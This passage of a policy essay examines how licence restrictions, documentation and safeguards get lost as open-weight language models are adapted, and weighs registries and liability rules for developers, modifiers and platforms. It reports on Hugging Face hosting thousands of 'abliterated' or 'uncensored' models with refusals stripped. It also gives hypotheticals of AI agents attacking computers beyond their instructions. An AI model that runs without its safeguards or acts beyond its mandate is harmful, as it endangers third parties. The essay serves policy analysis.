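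Chae and colleagues found restrictions on use in about a fifth of the models they examined. They argue that Apache 2.0 is incompatible with such restrictions because it grants broad rights unconditionally. If someone adapts a restricted model and labels the result Apache 2.0, the next developer sees a permission that the modifier had no right to give.

*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) sets out rules for detecting such breaks in a line of models. One rule covers Responsible AI Licences, which let people modify a model but ban certain harmful uses, and generally require adapted versions to keep the ban. If an adapted version is released under any other kind of licence, the restriction has been lost. A single break is enough to classify the whole line as incompatible.

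Restrictions can also disappear when nobody records them. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) traces a set of Kurdish speech models back to F5-TTS, whose code has a permissive licence but whose weights are for non-commercial use only. Hugging Face provides a licence field for models and another for datasets, and neither recorded this history. A Kurdish company that checked only the code's licence could build a product on weights it has no right to use commercially. The law is also unclear, because Creative Commons licences were written for creative works and no court has decided when one model counts as a derivative of another.

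Licences currently pass on permissions but include little about how a model behaves. The original developer could use the licence to require anyone who shares an adapted version to name the parent model and describe the change. The Commission's guidelines allow open-source licences to require attribution, so a duty to name the parent would probably be acceptable. It is less clear that a duty to rerun safety tests would be. Neither duty would constrain people who ignore licences, but both would help honest firms that later use the adapted model.

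Documentation is less reliable for lesser-known models. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites research in which the 1,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face had better model cards than the 1,000 least-downloaded. Chae and colleagues found no such pattern, but they looked only at the 500 most popular models, so the two findings are compatible. The first finding matters more here because a typical adapted model has few users.

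If the triage firm retrains its tool every six months, even a good model card for the January version may be wrong by July. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* suggests treating the accuracy of a regularly retrained system as a property of its training recipe, since figures for one set of weights do not describe the next. The firm would then report how much its results vary when it repeats the training.

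A public register could record more consistently which models were adapted from which. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national databases in which developers would have to enter their most advanced models before deployment and review the entries twice a year. Businesses would have to check that any such models they use are registered. To save work, developers could group models into families and keep full information only on the most capable member in each area.

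Requiring a separate entry only for adapted models that are more capable than their parents would hide the ones that matter most. A copy stripped of its safeguards is usually no more capable than its parent, so it could go without its own entry. A better rule would require a separate entry whenever an adaptation weakens safeguards. Hacker and Holweg's proposed database comes closer to this because it would cover modifications as well as original models.

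### Hugging Face and its altered models

Hugging Face is the closest thing to a register, and uploaders there choose the names, tags and descriptions. Stokel-Walker reported in November 2026 that in July the site had hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", which indicate that someone has removed the safeguards.

The count is a rough guide because it misses stripped models without such tags, may include duplicates, and does not show how many people used the models. It is also small compared with the more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen alone. But the tagged models include versions of some of the most capable open-weight models. The creator of the hacking model that Hugging Face removed in October also advertised an unrestricted Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said that another of its GLM-5.3 versions refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

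Hugging Face's ban on models designed for attacks is hard to apply to abliterated models, because a model whose refusals have been removed may not have been designed for any particular purpose. Andrew Arditi, who helped discover the method behind abliteration, told Stokel-Walker that he was "a bit torn" about such models.

If Hugging Face removes models because of what their creators say about them, creators will disclose less. Someone could delete the word "offensive" from a title and upload the same weights again. Honest users would lose a useful warning, and researchers would find it harder to count such models. Hugging Face could avoid this by testing popular uploads itself and showing the results, while counting an accurate label in the creator's favour. It could still remove a model for what it does. Testing every upload would be expensive, but the site could start with versions of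 the few models that are good at hacking or biology.

EU law gives the company little reason to do this. Under the Commission's guidelines, when a developer uploads a model to somebody else's site, the developer is the model's provider, not the site.

### Liability and what it would encourage

Disclosure duties require people to publish information, whereas liability makes them pay for harm. How liability is assigned also affects what developers choose to reveal.

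Hacker and Holweg would divide liability between a model's original developer and those who modify it. The original developer would generally not be liable for harm caused only by how someone else applies its model, unless, for example, it had failed to give adequate instructions or warn of known limitations. Someone who substantially modifies the model would become its "manufacturer" under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive and could be liable for defects. Hacker and Holweg want the same event to make a modifier both the new provider and the new manufacturer. Small firms would have simpler paperwork but the same liability.

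This would encourage original developers to publish the faults they know about, because a warning protects them. It could also discourage them from looking for more. Suppose a test costs $50,000 and would reveal a fault that costs the developer $200,000 in lost business once published. A developer liable only for known faults saves $250,000 by not running the test. Courts could remove this advantage by holding developers responsible for faults that reasonable testing would have found. Courts would also have to disregard vague warnings, because otherwise developers would avoid liability by stating in every model card that the model may be wrong about anything.

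Where the law draws the line matters as much as the division. If only modifiers above the one-third threshold became manufacturers, a person who stripped a model's safeguards would not be one. Hacker and Holweg's test would cover that person because it also depends on risk.

A court would still have to work out who caused the harm. Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping the original model so that experts can run the same request through it and the adapted version. If both the triage tool and the original model advise a patient with chest pain to wait, the fault probably predates the fine-tuning. With an open-weight model, the patient's lawyers could run this comparison themselves, provided they know which model the firm started from. Firms will gladly name the parent model if they expect the comparison to clear them, but otherwise they have a reason to conceal it. This is a good argument for making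 disclosure of the parent compulsory.

The original developer could instead be liable for all harm done with its model, including adapted versions. It would then test more thoroughly and warn people sooner, since each accident it prevented would save it money. But it could not stop others from retraining the weights, and it might protect itself by keeping its next model closed. Its lawyers might also advise against recording test results that a claimant could use. Lower damages for developers that had already published the relevant fault would give them less reason to avoid keeping such records.

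In the United States, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would go partway in this direction. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That describes an AI agent breaking into a stranger's computer on its own initiative more clearly than a model writing a scam email at a fraudster's request. When a model has been adapted, it is hard to decide whose intentions count. If a security firm trains a model to attack its clients' networks and the model attacks somebody else's, neither the firm nor the original developer intended that. A rule that held both liable would give the original developer a reason to publish what it knows about such behaviour, and the firm a reason to document its own training.

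Holding only the user who causes the harm responsible, as some people would, gives developers no legal reason to disclose anything, and victims often cannot find the user, though the rule has an obvious appeal when the user is a criminal. Modifiers who upload under a username are also hard to find. A hosting platform is easier to find and can usually afford to pay, but making it liable for every harmful upload would probably lead it to remove many legitimate models. Making it liable only for the harmful uploads it knows about would give it a reason not to test. Liability for ignoring a specific, credible report would avoid both problems, because the platform could not claim ignorance after receiving one.
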